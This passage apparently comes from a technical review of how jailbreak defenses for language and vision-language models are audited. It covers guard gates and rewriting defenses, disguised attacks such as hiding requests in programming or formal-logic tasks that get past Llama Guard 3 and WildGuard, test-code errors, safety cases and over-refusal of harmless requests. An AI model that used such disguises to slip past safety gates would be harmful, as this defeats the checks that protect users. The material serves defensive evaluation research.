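Zhang and colleagues found a regression with much better evidence about its cause. They studied gates in front of models that read text and images, and added a component that puts each input into plain language before the gate reads it, transcribing any image and restating any encoded request. If the gate passes the plain-language version, the model answers the original input. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that at least one of 11 attacks got through, with the gate alone and with the component added.

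| Gate | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% → 68% | 86% → 70% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% → 68% | 83% → 76% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% → 71% | 88% → 76% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% → 78% | 82% → 81% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% → 81% | 83% → 81% |

The component lowered attack success by 5.3 points on average but raised it by 12 points with Llama Guard 3 on Qwen2.5-VL. That increase has a p-value below 0.05 in McNemar's test, but none of the component's ten effects is statistically significant after correction for the study's 20 comparisons.

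Two further results make the rise more credible than its p-value alone would. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests on 100 new requests without changing any settings, and the rise appeared again. They also traced it to one attack, which hides the request inside a programming task and whose success rate rose from 2 to 49 percent. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94 percent of these prompts in their original form but only 21 percent after the component restated them. In one example, the restatement described a harmless request to write a function and omitted the hidden content.

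With the same weakness, the share of broken requests barely changed on InternVL3, even though Llama Guard 3's block rate for the programming attack fell from 92 to 12 percent. Gains and losses on different attacks can cancel out in this measure. None of the component's ten effects survives correction for multiple comparisons when all 11 attacks are included, but nine do when the programming attack is excluded.

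The rise in attack success with Llama Guard 3 doesn't contradict the rule that a gate can't increase attack success, because the rise is measured against the gate alone and the rule compares a gate with no gate. With no gate, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded for 89 percent of requests. The gate alone lowered that rate by 23 points, while the gate and the component together lowered it by 11. For an operator who already runs Llama Guard 3 and is considering the component, the right baseline is the gate alone.

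### Implementation errors

Mistakes in test code can create effects or hide them. Before submitting their paper, Zhang and colleagues checked their implementation of each attack and defense against its published description, and reran the affected tests after making corrections. They had given two older defenses, ECSO and Semantic Smoothing, the plain request behind each encoded attack, which a real defender would not have. Correcting this changed the share of broken requests by between −4 and +7 percentage points. Most of the nonzero effects in the audit by Pratap and colleagues are no larger than these changes.

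Another mistake affected harmless requests. The test was meant to present each request only as an image, but one version of the data also left it in the text field. A text-only gate blocked 74 percent of the harmless images in that version and none after the text was removed. The high block rate could have been mistaken for evidence that the gate was overcautious.

Faulty attacks can make a defense look better than it is. One of the 11 attacks uses another model to translate requests into classical Chinese. That model refused to translate 26 of the 100 requests, and the test sent those refusals to the target as if they were attacks, so those 26 attempts could not succeed. Removing the attack changed the share of broken requests by up to 6 percentage points, which limits how much the fault can have distorted the results.

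For gates, logging the exact text the model receives in each arm would catch many such errors, because every prompt that passes the gate should match its baseline counterpart character for character. Such a log would have let Pratap and colleagues confirm or rule out altered prompts as the cause of the five gate rises.

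## Attribution: how much of the safety comes from the defense

When a pipeline with a gate refuses an attack, either the gate has blocked the prompt or the model has declined to answer it. The attack success rate counts both as failed attacks, so it can be equally low whether the gate blocks every attack or none. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports an example with 100 harmful requests printed in images. A pipeline using InternVL3 8B refused all 100 with a gate that reads images and 91 with a gate that reads only text. The image-reading gate blocked 99 of the requests, while the text-only gate blocked none, so the model itself declined all 91.

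### Counting blocks and refusals apart

When a gate blocks a prompt, the pipeline returns a fixed refusal text and never queries the model. A response therefore can't be both a block and a model refusal, and an auditor can count the two separately in responses that the test has already stored. The match with the fixed text has to be exact, because a looser one would include some of the model's own refusals. The gate's share is

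share = gate blocks ÷ (gate blocks + model refusals)

The table shows how much of the safety comes from WildGuard, a text-only gate, when it is placed in front of InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B, with 100 prompts per cell. The last two rows cover attacks that disguise a request as a programming exercise or as formal logic.

| What WildGuard read | Gate blocks | Model refusals | Gate's share |
|---|---|---|---|
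| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The gate, models and judge were the same throughout. The researchers devised this analysis after collecting the data, so they then registered predictions, which held on 20 further cells.

They conclude that the gate produces a minority of the refusals when it reads what the attacker sent, but this depends on what counts as a refusal. On the programming attack, 13 of InternVL3's 34 refusals and 14 of Pixtral's 35 also contained content that the harm judge marked as a successful attack. If those responses don't count as refusals, the gate's share on that attack rises to 57 percent for both models. On the formal-logic attack, its share stays below half.

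### A large share with no effect

The gate's share of refusals doesn't measure how many attacks would have succeeded without the gate. Suppose a model on its own refuses 60 of 100 attacks and answers the other 40. A gate is then added that blocks 50 prompts, all of them among the 60 that the model would have refused. The pipeline now produces 50 blocks, 10 model refusals and 40 harmful answers. The gate accounts for 83 percent of the refusals, but the attack success rate is still 40 percent, the same as without it.

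A gate that blocked only 10 prompts, all among the 40 that the model answers, would have a share of 14 percent and lower attack success by 10 points. For any gate,

effect = −(blocked attacks that the model would have answered harmfully) ÷ all attacks

The data include a close match for the first of these invented gates. The table shows results for 100 undisguised harmful requests sent as text.

| Gate and model | Gate blocks | Gate's share | Attack success, without → with gate |
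|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, InternVL3 | 81 | 84% | 5% → 5% |
| Llama Guard 3, Pixtral | 81 | 89% | 45% → 9% |
| WildGuard, InternVL3 | 100 | 100% | 5% → 0% |
| WildGuard, Pixtral | 100 | 100% | 45% → 0% |

Llama Guard 3 produced 84 percent of the refusals on InternVL3 but prevented no harm that the test could detect. On Pixtral, the same 81 blocks lowered attack success by 36 points. A gate's share of refusals shows its effect on safety only when that share is zero, since a gate that blocks nothing can't have changed the outcome.

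Many blocks of disguised attacks were also redundant. WildGuard blocked 28 of the programming attacks on each model, but attack success fell by only 9 points on InternVL3 and 16 on Pixtral. A repeat of the experiment found drops of 16 and 14 points, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

An auditor can avoid much of that noise when the defense is a gate, because a gate passes prompts on unchanged. The auditor runs the undefended model once, runs the gate on the same prompts, and counts the successful attacks that the gate would have blocked. Both arms use the same answers, so the answers can't vary between them. This doesn't work for transforming defenses, which change the prompt. They also don't block anything, so they have no share to calculate.

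### Defenses shown the undisguised request

The 99 percent share comes from a test in which WildGuard received a text that no deployed gate would receive. A collection of disguised attacks usually stores the plain request alongside the disguised version. If the test code gives the plain request to the gate and the disguised one to the model, the gate has a much easier task than in real use. At the detective publisher, the filter would receive "Who is the murderer?" every time a reader disguised that question as a request for the confession letter.

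The researchers call the resulting gap "grant inflation" because the evaluation grants the defense information it would not have. They measured it for WildGuard, ECSO and Semantic Smoothing. The table shows attack success when the defense reads the plain request, attack success when it reads the attack as sent, and the inflation in points.

| Defense | InternVL3, programming | InternVL3, formal logic | Pixtral, programming | Pixtral, formal logic |
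|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1% → 48% (47) | 1% → 25% (24) | 1% → 44% (43) | 1% → 31% (30) |
| ECSO | 12% → 48% (36) | 26% → 43% (17) | 29% → 52% (23) | 35% → 47% (12) |
| Semantic Smoothing | 3% → 2% (−1) | 33% → 30% (−3) | 3% → 2% (−1) | 49% → 47% (−2) |

ECSO does nothing unless a prompt includes an image, so the researchers attached an unrelated one. Compared with an undefended model given the same image, ECSO lowered attack success by 8 to 38 points when it read the plain request. When it read the attack as sent, attack success changed by −7 to +4 points, and none of the four results was statistically significant.

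WildGuard still lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points when it was given the attack as sent, but the faulty test would have shown a reduction of 38 to 59 points. The smaller benefit is probably real, because WildGuard again lowered attack success in all four cells of the repeat experiment, by 14 to 28 points. In the original experiment, however, at most one of its reductions is significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons. Only three of the twelve effects measured without the plain request are significant, and two of those must be Semantic Smoothing's large reductions on the programming attack.

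Semantic Smoothing showed no inflation because it always rewrites the disguised prompt. It uses the plain request only in an internal vote that picks one of the answers already written. The plain request changed which answer the vote picked in nearly every case, but almost never changed whether that answer was harmful.

The largest single effect in the study was on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where ECSO reduced the programming attack's success rate by 63 points, from 68 to 5 percent, when given the plain request. When ECSO received the attack as sent, the reduction was 3 points and not significant. The researchers had collected those two figures on different days. When they ran both versions together, the reduction without the plain request was 11 points, again not significant. The exact correction is therefore uncertain, but most of the 63-point reduction came from giving ECSO the plain request.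 Providing the plain request doesn't always increase the measured reduction. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the formal-logic attack, the reduction was 24 points with the plain request and 27 without it.

An adaptive attack would not expose this mistake, because disguising a request cannot cause an error in a gate that never has to evaluate it.

### A refuted prediction about the cause

ECSO works in up to four steps. The model answers the prompt, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model describes the image and writes a new answer from that description without seeing the image. Each step after the first includes a copy of the user's request, and the plain text can enter through that copy.

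The researchers supplied the plain request to one step of ECSO at a time. In the step that writes the new answer, it lowered the success of the programming attack by 18 points on InternVL3 and 26 on Pixtral. In the harm verdict, it changed attack success by no more than 4 points in any cell, although the researchers had predicted it would matter most there because that step makes the decision. The plain request worked by replacing the attack in the prompt that the model finally answered, and the model refused it as it would any openly harmful request. It did not make ECSO better at detecting attacks.

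The test does not fully rule out a role for the verdict, though. ECSO writes a new answer only if the verdict is that the old one is harmful, so a more accurate verdict helps only when the new answer is also safer. Changing one step at a time can't reveal such a joint effect. On InternVL3 with the formal-logic attack, supplying the plain request to all three steps lowered attack success by 17 points, while supplying it to any single step raised it by 3 to 6 points. Unless chance explains the difference, the reduction came from a combination of steps. The researchers claim their explanation only for the programming attack.

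### How the mistake gets into test code

The original ECSO code builds every step from a single prompt field, so it doesn't separate the text the attacker sent from the request behind it. Someone who faithfully adapts this code to disguised attacks can introduce the error without noticing, because the test still runs normally and shows a lower attack success rate.

To see how common the hazard is, the researchers inspected the released code of four other test systems and of MM-SafetyBench, a widely used benchmark of image-based attacks. MM-SafetyBench stores the plain request and the attacker's text in adjacent fields without marking which is which. One defense stores the plain request with each record but never uses it. Another cannot be affected because it reads the model's output instead of the prompt. A detector keeps the two texts in separate fields and documents the difference, which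 is the remedy the researchers recommend.

None of this code had produced an inflated published result. The researchers therefore claim a structural hazard that inflated results in one known case, their own ECSO measurements, rather than an error across the field. The size of the inflation may also differ in other settings, since the comparison of three defenses covers only two models and two kinds of disguise. In the repeat experiment, the defenses kept the same order, but one of ECSO's four figures fell from 23 to 10 points.

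### Switching layers on and off

Auditors can assess a single gate in front of a model by counting what it blocks, but for a pipeline with several layers they more often change one layer and measure the difference. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, did this with small simulated servers standing in for language-model applications. One server had no defenses, one had only a filter for known jailbreak phrases, and one had only budget controls, which limit response length, the choice of model and the number of requests per second. A fourth had both the filter and the budget controls, along with further protections.

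A set of 17 test attacks produced 12 jailbreak findings on the undefended server. The phrase filter alone reduced them to zero, and so did the budget controls alone, so either layer could receive credit for preventing all 12. If an auditor had started with both layers and removed either one, the count would presumably have stayed at zero, and neither layer would have received credit.

The overlap came partly from how the test was run. All the attacks came from one address, and earlier bursts of requests used up the allowance, so the server rejected later jailbreak prompts without examining them. When Maiorano sent requests more slowly in a separate test, the budget controls blocked none of 60 prompts and the phrase filter blocked six.

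Measuring how layers interact requires testing every combination, as Maiorano points out. That takes four configurations for two layers and 32 for five.

Maiorano also placed a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the phrase filter and found the same block rates as with the filter alone. He concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts, but acknowledges that isolating its effect would require a test without the filter. However, the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the response contained the filter's fixed refusal text or an error code, so a refusal in Gemini's own words would not have been counted. The block rates may therefore match only because the same filter blocked the same prompts in both tests.

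### Locating the stage that fails

Another approach is to identify where in a pipeline attacks get through. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) groups attacks by the stage each is meant to evade and uses their success rates to infer which stages of commercial systems are weakest. These inferences are uncertain because they are made from outside the system. An attack that produces a harmful answer has passed every stage, including those it wasn't designed to evade. When an attack fails, the response may not reveal which stage stopped it, so a strong later stage can make a weak earlier one look effective.

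An operator with access to the logs can directly record which layer stopped each attack. The gate's share is the simplest version of this method, with the gate as the first layer and the model as the second. The method credits each attack entirely to the first layer that stops it, even if the next layer would have stopped it too.

If gates A and B each block the same 80 of 100 attacks, and the model answers everything that reaches it, the gates together prevent 80 harmful answers. The credit each gate receives depends on the attribution method.

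| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Record which layer stopped each attack, with A first | 80 | 0 |
| Add one gate to the undefended model | 80 | 80 |
| Remove one gate from the full pipeline | 0 | 0 |

Removing one gate measures how much protection an operator would lose by switching it off while the other keeps working. Adding only that gate to the undefended model measures how much protection it would provide if the other failed. An operator who relies on layered defenses needs both results, because a layer that looks redundant in the removal test may serve as a backup.

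### Model choice and defense choice

Pratap and colleagues, who study attribution at a larger scale, argue that on a given attack surface, the choice of model matters more than the choice of defense. In their single-turn tests, a resistant model with no defense was always safer than a vulnerable model with any of the five defenses. Four models had no successful attacks without a defense, while even with the most effective defense for each, attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time on Phi-4 and 28 percent on Granite.

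The results table from Pratap and colleagues strongly supports the claim that attack success depends more on the model than on the defense. Across the table's 30 cells for single-turn attacks on defended models, differences between models account for about 88 percent of the variation in attack success, and differences between defenses account for about 1 percent. The rest comes from particular combinations of model and defense, or from chance. This breakdown is better evidence than the significance test they cite, which shows that the models differ but doesn't compare those differences with the differences between defenses.

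These percentages depend on which models and defenses the study included. It combined models that refused everything with one that answered 56 of 100 attacks, and most of its defenses weren't designed for such attacks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* shows the opposite pattern with a different selection. When the defense read the attack as sent, the programming attack succeeded 2 percent of the time on both InternVL3 and Pixtral with Semantic Smoothing, but 48 percent of the time on InternVL3 and 44 percent on Pixtral with WildGuard. Changing the defense changed the success rate by more than 40 points, while changing the model changed it by at most 4.

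The defenses also had no room to improve safety on the four resistant models, but a stronger attack might succeed on those models often enough for a defense to matter.

Even in Pratap and colleagues' data, the choice of defense could make a substantial difference for a given model. Attack success on Granite ranged from 28 percent with Self-Denoised Smoothing to 62.5 percent with Semantic Smoothing. An operator who needs Granite for other reasons would gain little from knowing that Qwen is safer.

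Pratap and colleagues restrict their claim to a single attack surface because DeepSeek had a perfect single-message score but did worst in conversations. They tested only one defense in conversations, with no baseline, so their data can't show whether the choice of model or defense matters more there.

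## Running an audit and reporting it

Pratap and colleagues condense their study into a four-step audit that an operator can run before trusting a defense:

1. Write down the assumption the defense relies on. If its paper doesn't state one, reconstruct it from the design.
2. Do the arithmetic. Check whether the number of votes could certify anything, and read the conditions behind any claim of optimality.
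3. Measure in both directions, and report rises above the baseline as prominently as falls.
4. Test at least one family of multi-turn attacks.

The first two steps require no computing and can rule out a defense before anyone runs a model. But an operator who followed all four steps could still approve a bad defense. The list includes no harmless requests, so a gate that blocks everything would pass. It includes multi-turn attacks but no undefended conversations to compare them with, no do-nothing control, and no adaptive attacker.

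### The AI Security Institute's five principles

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for developers of frontier models. It covers misuse safeguards, meaning technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model.

Developers first state what the safeguards must achieve. Usage policies usually forbid certain actions by users, and the institute recommends turning each ban into a requirement on the safeguards. At the detective publisher, "readers may not ask for the murderer's name" would become "the safeguards must prevent readers from learning the murderer's name". The requirement should also specify which attackers it covers, such as readers with one account and a weekend of free time.

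Developers then list the safeguards they plan to use. System safeguards, which include jailbreak defenses, stop people with access from getting harmful output. Access safeguards keep attackers off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the protection effective over time.

The third step is to document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The evidence can come from red teaming, fixed datasets or automated attacks, and red teams can test the safeguards together or one at a time. The institute wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess the developer's evidence. The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.

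Finally, developers decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify deployment. The institute sees value in having outsiders review this justification and in publishing it, redacted if necessary. An accompanying template restates the principles as concrete questions for developers.

### From test results to a deployment decision

The written justification is often called a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, quotes a British defence standard that defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Once the model can do it, the developer needs a case based on safeguards.

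Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get them answered. This produces a curve for each red-teamer of requests answered against hours spent evading safeguards. The developer measures some safeguards separately. For example, red-teamers who would have been banned during the main test keep their accounts but receive a time penalty, and a second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

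An "uplift model" converts these hours into risk:

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of misuse attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time that people are willing to invest. The uplift is the risk with the protected model deployed minus the risk with no model at all. (The paper prints the unprotected model's p(t) in the formula for the second of these risks, where its definitions call for the chance of success without a model.)

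Safeguards enter by delaying the attacker. If someone makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose 40 people a year attempt some harm, and with an unprotected model each has a 10 percent chance of success after 30 requests, made at two a day. If all 40 persist for the 15 days this takes, four succeed on average. If evading the safeguards adds 45 days and only five people persist for all 60, the average falls to 0.5. If 0.2 would have succeeded without any model, the safeguards have cut the uplift from 3.8 successes a year to 0.3. The developer multiplies the remaining uplift by the damage per success and compares the result with a risk threshold set in advance.

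The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this link between measurement and threshold as its main contribution. The hypothetical developer deploys only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps the red team working after release, and corrects the deployment within a month if the forecast gets too high. In one simulation, a jailbreak that works on every request suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a correction within a month would be fast enough. It would be too slow for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

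### Whether the system is safe and whether the defense works

The institute wants to know whether the whole system is safe enough, while a researcher usually wants to know whether one defense works. A system whose model refuses everything can be safe even if its gate is useless. A gate that cuts attack success from 60 to 30 percent clearly works, but the system may still be too dangerous to release.

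The two questions also need different baselines. The unprotected model in the safety case is a version trained to answer every request, so the comparison counts the model's own refusals as an effect of the safeguards. An audit of a gate uses a model that still refuses in both arms. The safety case also differs in measuring attackers' time, which cannot be calculated from an attack success rate.

The safety case's main claim concerns only risk, so a system that refused every request would satisfy it. A developer has commercial reasons to avoid that, but an operator reading the case would still need another source for the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests the system refuses.

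### What developers and outside testers reported in 2026

The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) exclude the safeguards that run in production, so they measure the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. These figures compare two models, not the same system with and without a defense.

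The gap may also overstate the progress. For the system card's fixed attack set, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to break earlier GPT models, and it says it therefore expected those models to score lower. If the cyber set was built similarly, the older model started at a disadvantage. As a useful precaution, OpenAI generated half of the fixed set's prompts with an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data.

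Developers report refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections for single-turn harmful requests, single-turn harmless requests and multi-turn tests, and the company describes Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI reports that Astra, again tested without system-level safeguards, improves on its predecessors in safety and helpfulness. Yet those safeguards are a likely source of false alarms. OpenAI warns that they may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no direct link to cybersecurity, but does not say how often this happens.

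Reports describe attacker effort in different ways. OpenAI tested Astra with multi-turn attackers that adapt to its answers, and counted the model as passing only if it withstood every attempt in the attacker's budget. The red-teaming company Gray Swan tested prompt injections against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* calls breaking that model's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

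Outside testers have kept finding jailbreaks that get past model defenses. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. That time measures attacker effort, but a safety case needs the full curve of attack success against effort, not only the time to the first universal jailbreak.

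The closest of these results to a baseline comparison comes from Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, which, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust, gave better safety results with the claude.ai app's system prompt than without it. None of the other results compares the same model with and without its production classifiers on the same attacks, or gives the share of harmless requests those classifiers block. An operator would need both measurements to know what the classifiers contribute.

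### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose the detective publisher is choosing between two models and two defenses. One defense, the gate, checks each message separately. The other, the rewriter, paraphrases the whole conversation seven times and decides the answer by vote. The auditor uses 400 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests on each of two surfaces, single messages and five-turn conversations. Without a defense, Model A refuses 2 percent of the harmless requests and Model B refuses 3 percent.

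The publisher decides in advance that a defense must lower attack success by at least 5 percentage points and add at most 3 percentage points of refusals of harmless requests. Both 95 percent intervals must lie within those limits. All the numbers are invented.

| Defense | Model | Surface | Attack success without | Attack success with | Effect (95% interval) | Added refusals (95% interval) | Passes |
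|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | A | Single | 40% | 12% | −28.0 (−32.6 to −23.8) | +0.8 (0.4 to 1.6) | yes |
| Gate | A | Conversation | 50% | 44% | −6.0 (−8.8 to −4.1) | +3.0 (2.1 to 4.3) | no |
| Gate | B | Single | 4% | 3% | −1.0 (−2.5 to −0.4) | +0.7 (0.3 to 1.4) | no |
| Gate | B | Conversation | 30% | 28% | −2.0 (−3.9 to −1.0) | +2.9 (2.0 to 4.1) | no |
| Rewriter | A | Single | 40% | 22% | −18.0 (−22.9 to −13.1) | +1.0 (0.1 to 1.9) | yes |
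| Rewriter | A | Conversation | 50% | 35% | −15.0 (−20.2 to −9.8) | +0.8 (−0.1 to 1.7) | yes |
| Rewriter | B | Single | 4% | 9% | +5.0 (+2.3 to +7.7) | +7.0 (5.2 to 8.8) | no |
| Rewriter | B | Conversation | 30% | 18% | −12.0 (−16.3 to −7.7) | +6.0 (4.3 to 7.7) | no |

For the gate, the auditor reuses the undefended answers, so each effect is a simple proportion with a Wilson interval. For the rewriter, the auditor compares outcomes attack by attack. If b attacks newly get through, c are newly stopped and n is the total, the standard error of the effect is

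√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. On Model B's single messages, the rewriter let through 26 new attacks and stopped 6, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0005, so this regression survives a correction for eight cells.

On Model A, the rewriter passes on both surfaces. The gate passes only on single messages, where it does better than the rewriter. Neither defense passes on Model B. Each part of the table affects that verdict.

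| Left out of the report | What the publisher would conclude |
|---|---|
| Models (results averaged over both) | The rewriter fails everywhere, because it adds 4.0 and 3.4 points of refusals on the two surfaces. The regression on Model B disappears. |
| Surfaces (results averaged over both) | The gate passes on Model A with a fall of 17 points, so the publisher relies on it in conversations. |
| Baseline, and with it the effect | The gate does its best work on Model B's single messages, at 3 percent. It stopped only 4 of 400 attacks there. |
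| Success rates (only effects reported) | Model A with the rewriter is the safest choice. Model B with no defense lets fewer attacks through on both surfaces. |
| Added refusals | The rewriter passes on Model B in conversations. |
| Intervals | The gate passes on Model A in conversations, because −6.0 and +3.0 meet both limits. |

The example assumes that the judge was equally accurate in every arm and that a do-nothing control stayed close to the baseline. It includes no adaptive attacks, so a pass means only that the defense is worth testing further. It also can't show what would happen if the publisher ran the gate and the rewriter together.

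### Sample sizes for a five-point regression

Auditors usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect they care about at the usual 5 percent significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the defense, a test that treats the arms as separate groups needs about

attacks per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| Success rate without the defense | Attacks per arm to detect a rise of 5 points |
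|---|---|
| 4% | 380 |
| 10% | 680 |
| 24% | 1,220 |
| 50% | 1,560 |

Pratap and colleagues used 100 attacks for most cells. At Phi-4's baseline of 24 percent, a sample of that size has about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a 5-point rise. An 80 percent chance of detection would require a rise of about 18 points.

Pairing the outcomes usually reduces the number:

attacks = 7.85 × (share of attacks whose outcome changes) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

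If the defense changes the outcome of 10 percent of attacks, about 310 attacks are enough to reliably detect a 5-point rise. If it changes 30 percent, the auditor needs about 940. In the worked example, 400 attacks were more than enough for the rewriter on Model B's single messages, where 8 percent of outcomes changed, but would have been too few to reliably detect a 5-point rise on Model A. Correcting for eight cells increases the number of attacks needed by about 60 percent. These figures assume that the attacks are independent.

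Detecting small differences in over-refusal takes far more prompts. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic system card, gives refusal rates for harmless requests of 0.23 percent for Opus 4.5 and 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Reliably telling those two rates apart takes nearly 7,000 prompts per model.

### Which tests to run first

The undefended half of the worked audit requires 16,800 model answers, because each conversation has five turns. The gate adds only its own checks. The rewriter needs seven answers for each one a user sees, which brings the total to 117,600, plus the computation for the rewriting itself. Xu and colleagues note that defenses that avoid retraining the model often shift computation to inference, so operators also need the extra computation for every request after deployment.

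An auditor with little money should start with inexpensive tests that can reject a defense. After the auditor checks the defense's assumption and the arithmetic, the best next step is probably a run of a few dozen prompts with full logs. The run should include attacks the defense was built to stop and a do-nothing control.

If the defense is a gate, the auditor should test harmless requests next, because thousands of them can be run through the gate without querying the model. The auditor should then measure the undefended success rate on each surface and spend the budget for paired tests on surfaces where the undefended model answers some attacks and refuses others. On those surfaces, a hundred attacks can expose a complete failure of the defense, but not a 5-percentage-point regression.

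Adaptive attacks come last and are run only on defenses that have passed every other test. In the worked audit, three of the eight cells need them. An auditor who lacks the resources to run adaptive attacks should say so in the report and limit the claim to known attacks.

### Whether to publish the attacks

One argument against publishing full attack details is that, in the terms of the safety case, publication cuts the time every attacker needs to evade safeguards to almost nothing. Another is that it spoils the test, because developers can train on the prompts.

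Outsiders can't check the audit without the prompts. They can't tell whether an attack was faulty, whether the 100 prompts were variations on 20 templates, or whether the judge misclassified the answers. Operators would have to trust a success rate reported by auditors who may have built a competing defense.

Pratap and colleagues publish their attack prompts but withhold the harmful answers. That seems reasonable, since most of the prompts were already public. Publishing a new jailbreak that works on every request to a widely used model would be much harder to defend, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness.

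Readers can check much of an audit without seeing the text of the attacks. An auditor can give each attack a code number and publish its outcome in every arm, along with its template family, the judge's label and any human label. Readers could then recompute the paired tests, the union over attacks and the corrections for judge error. The auditor can also publish the harmless prompts and the defense's settings and code, and share the attack prompts with vetted researchers who agree to keep them private. A cryptographic hash of the prompt file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file) would let those researchers confirm that they have the prompts used in the audit.
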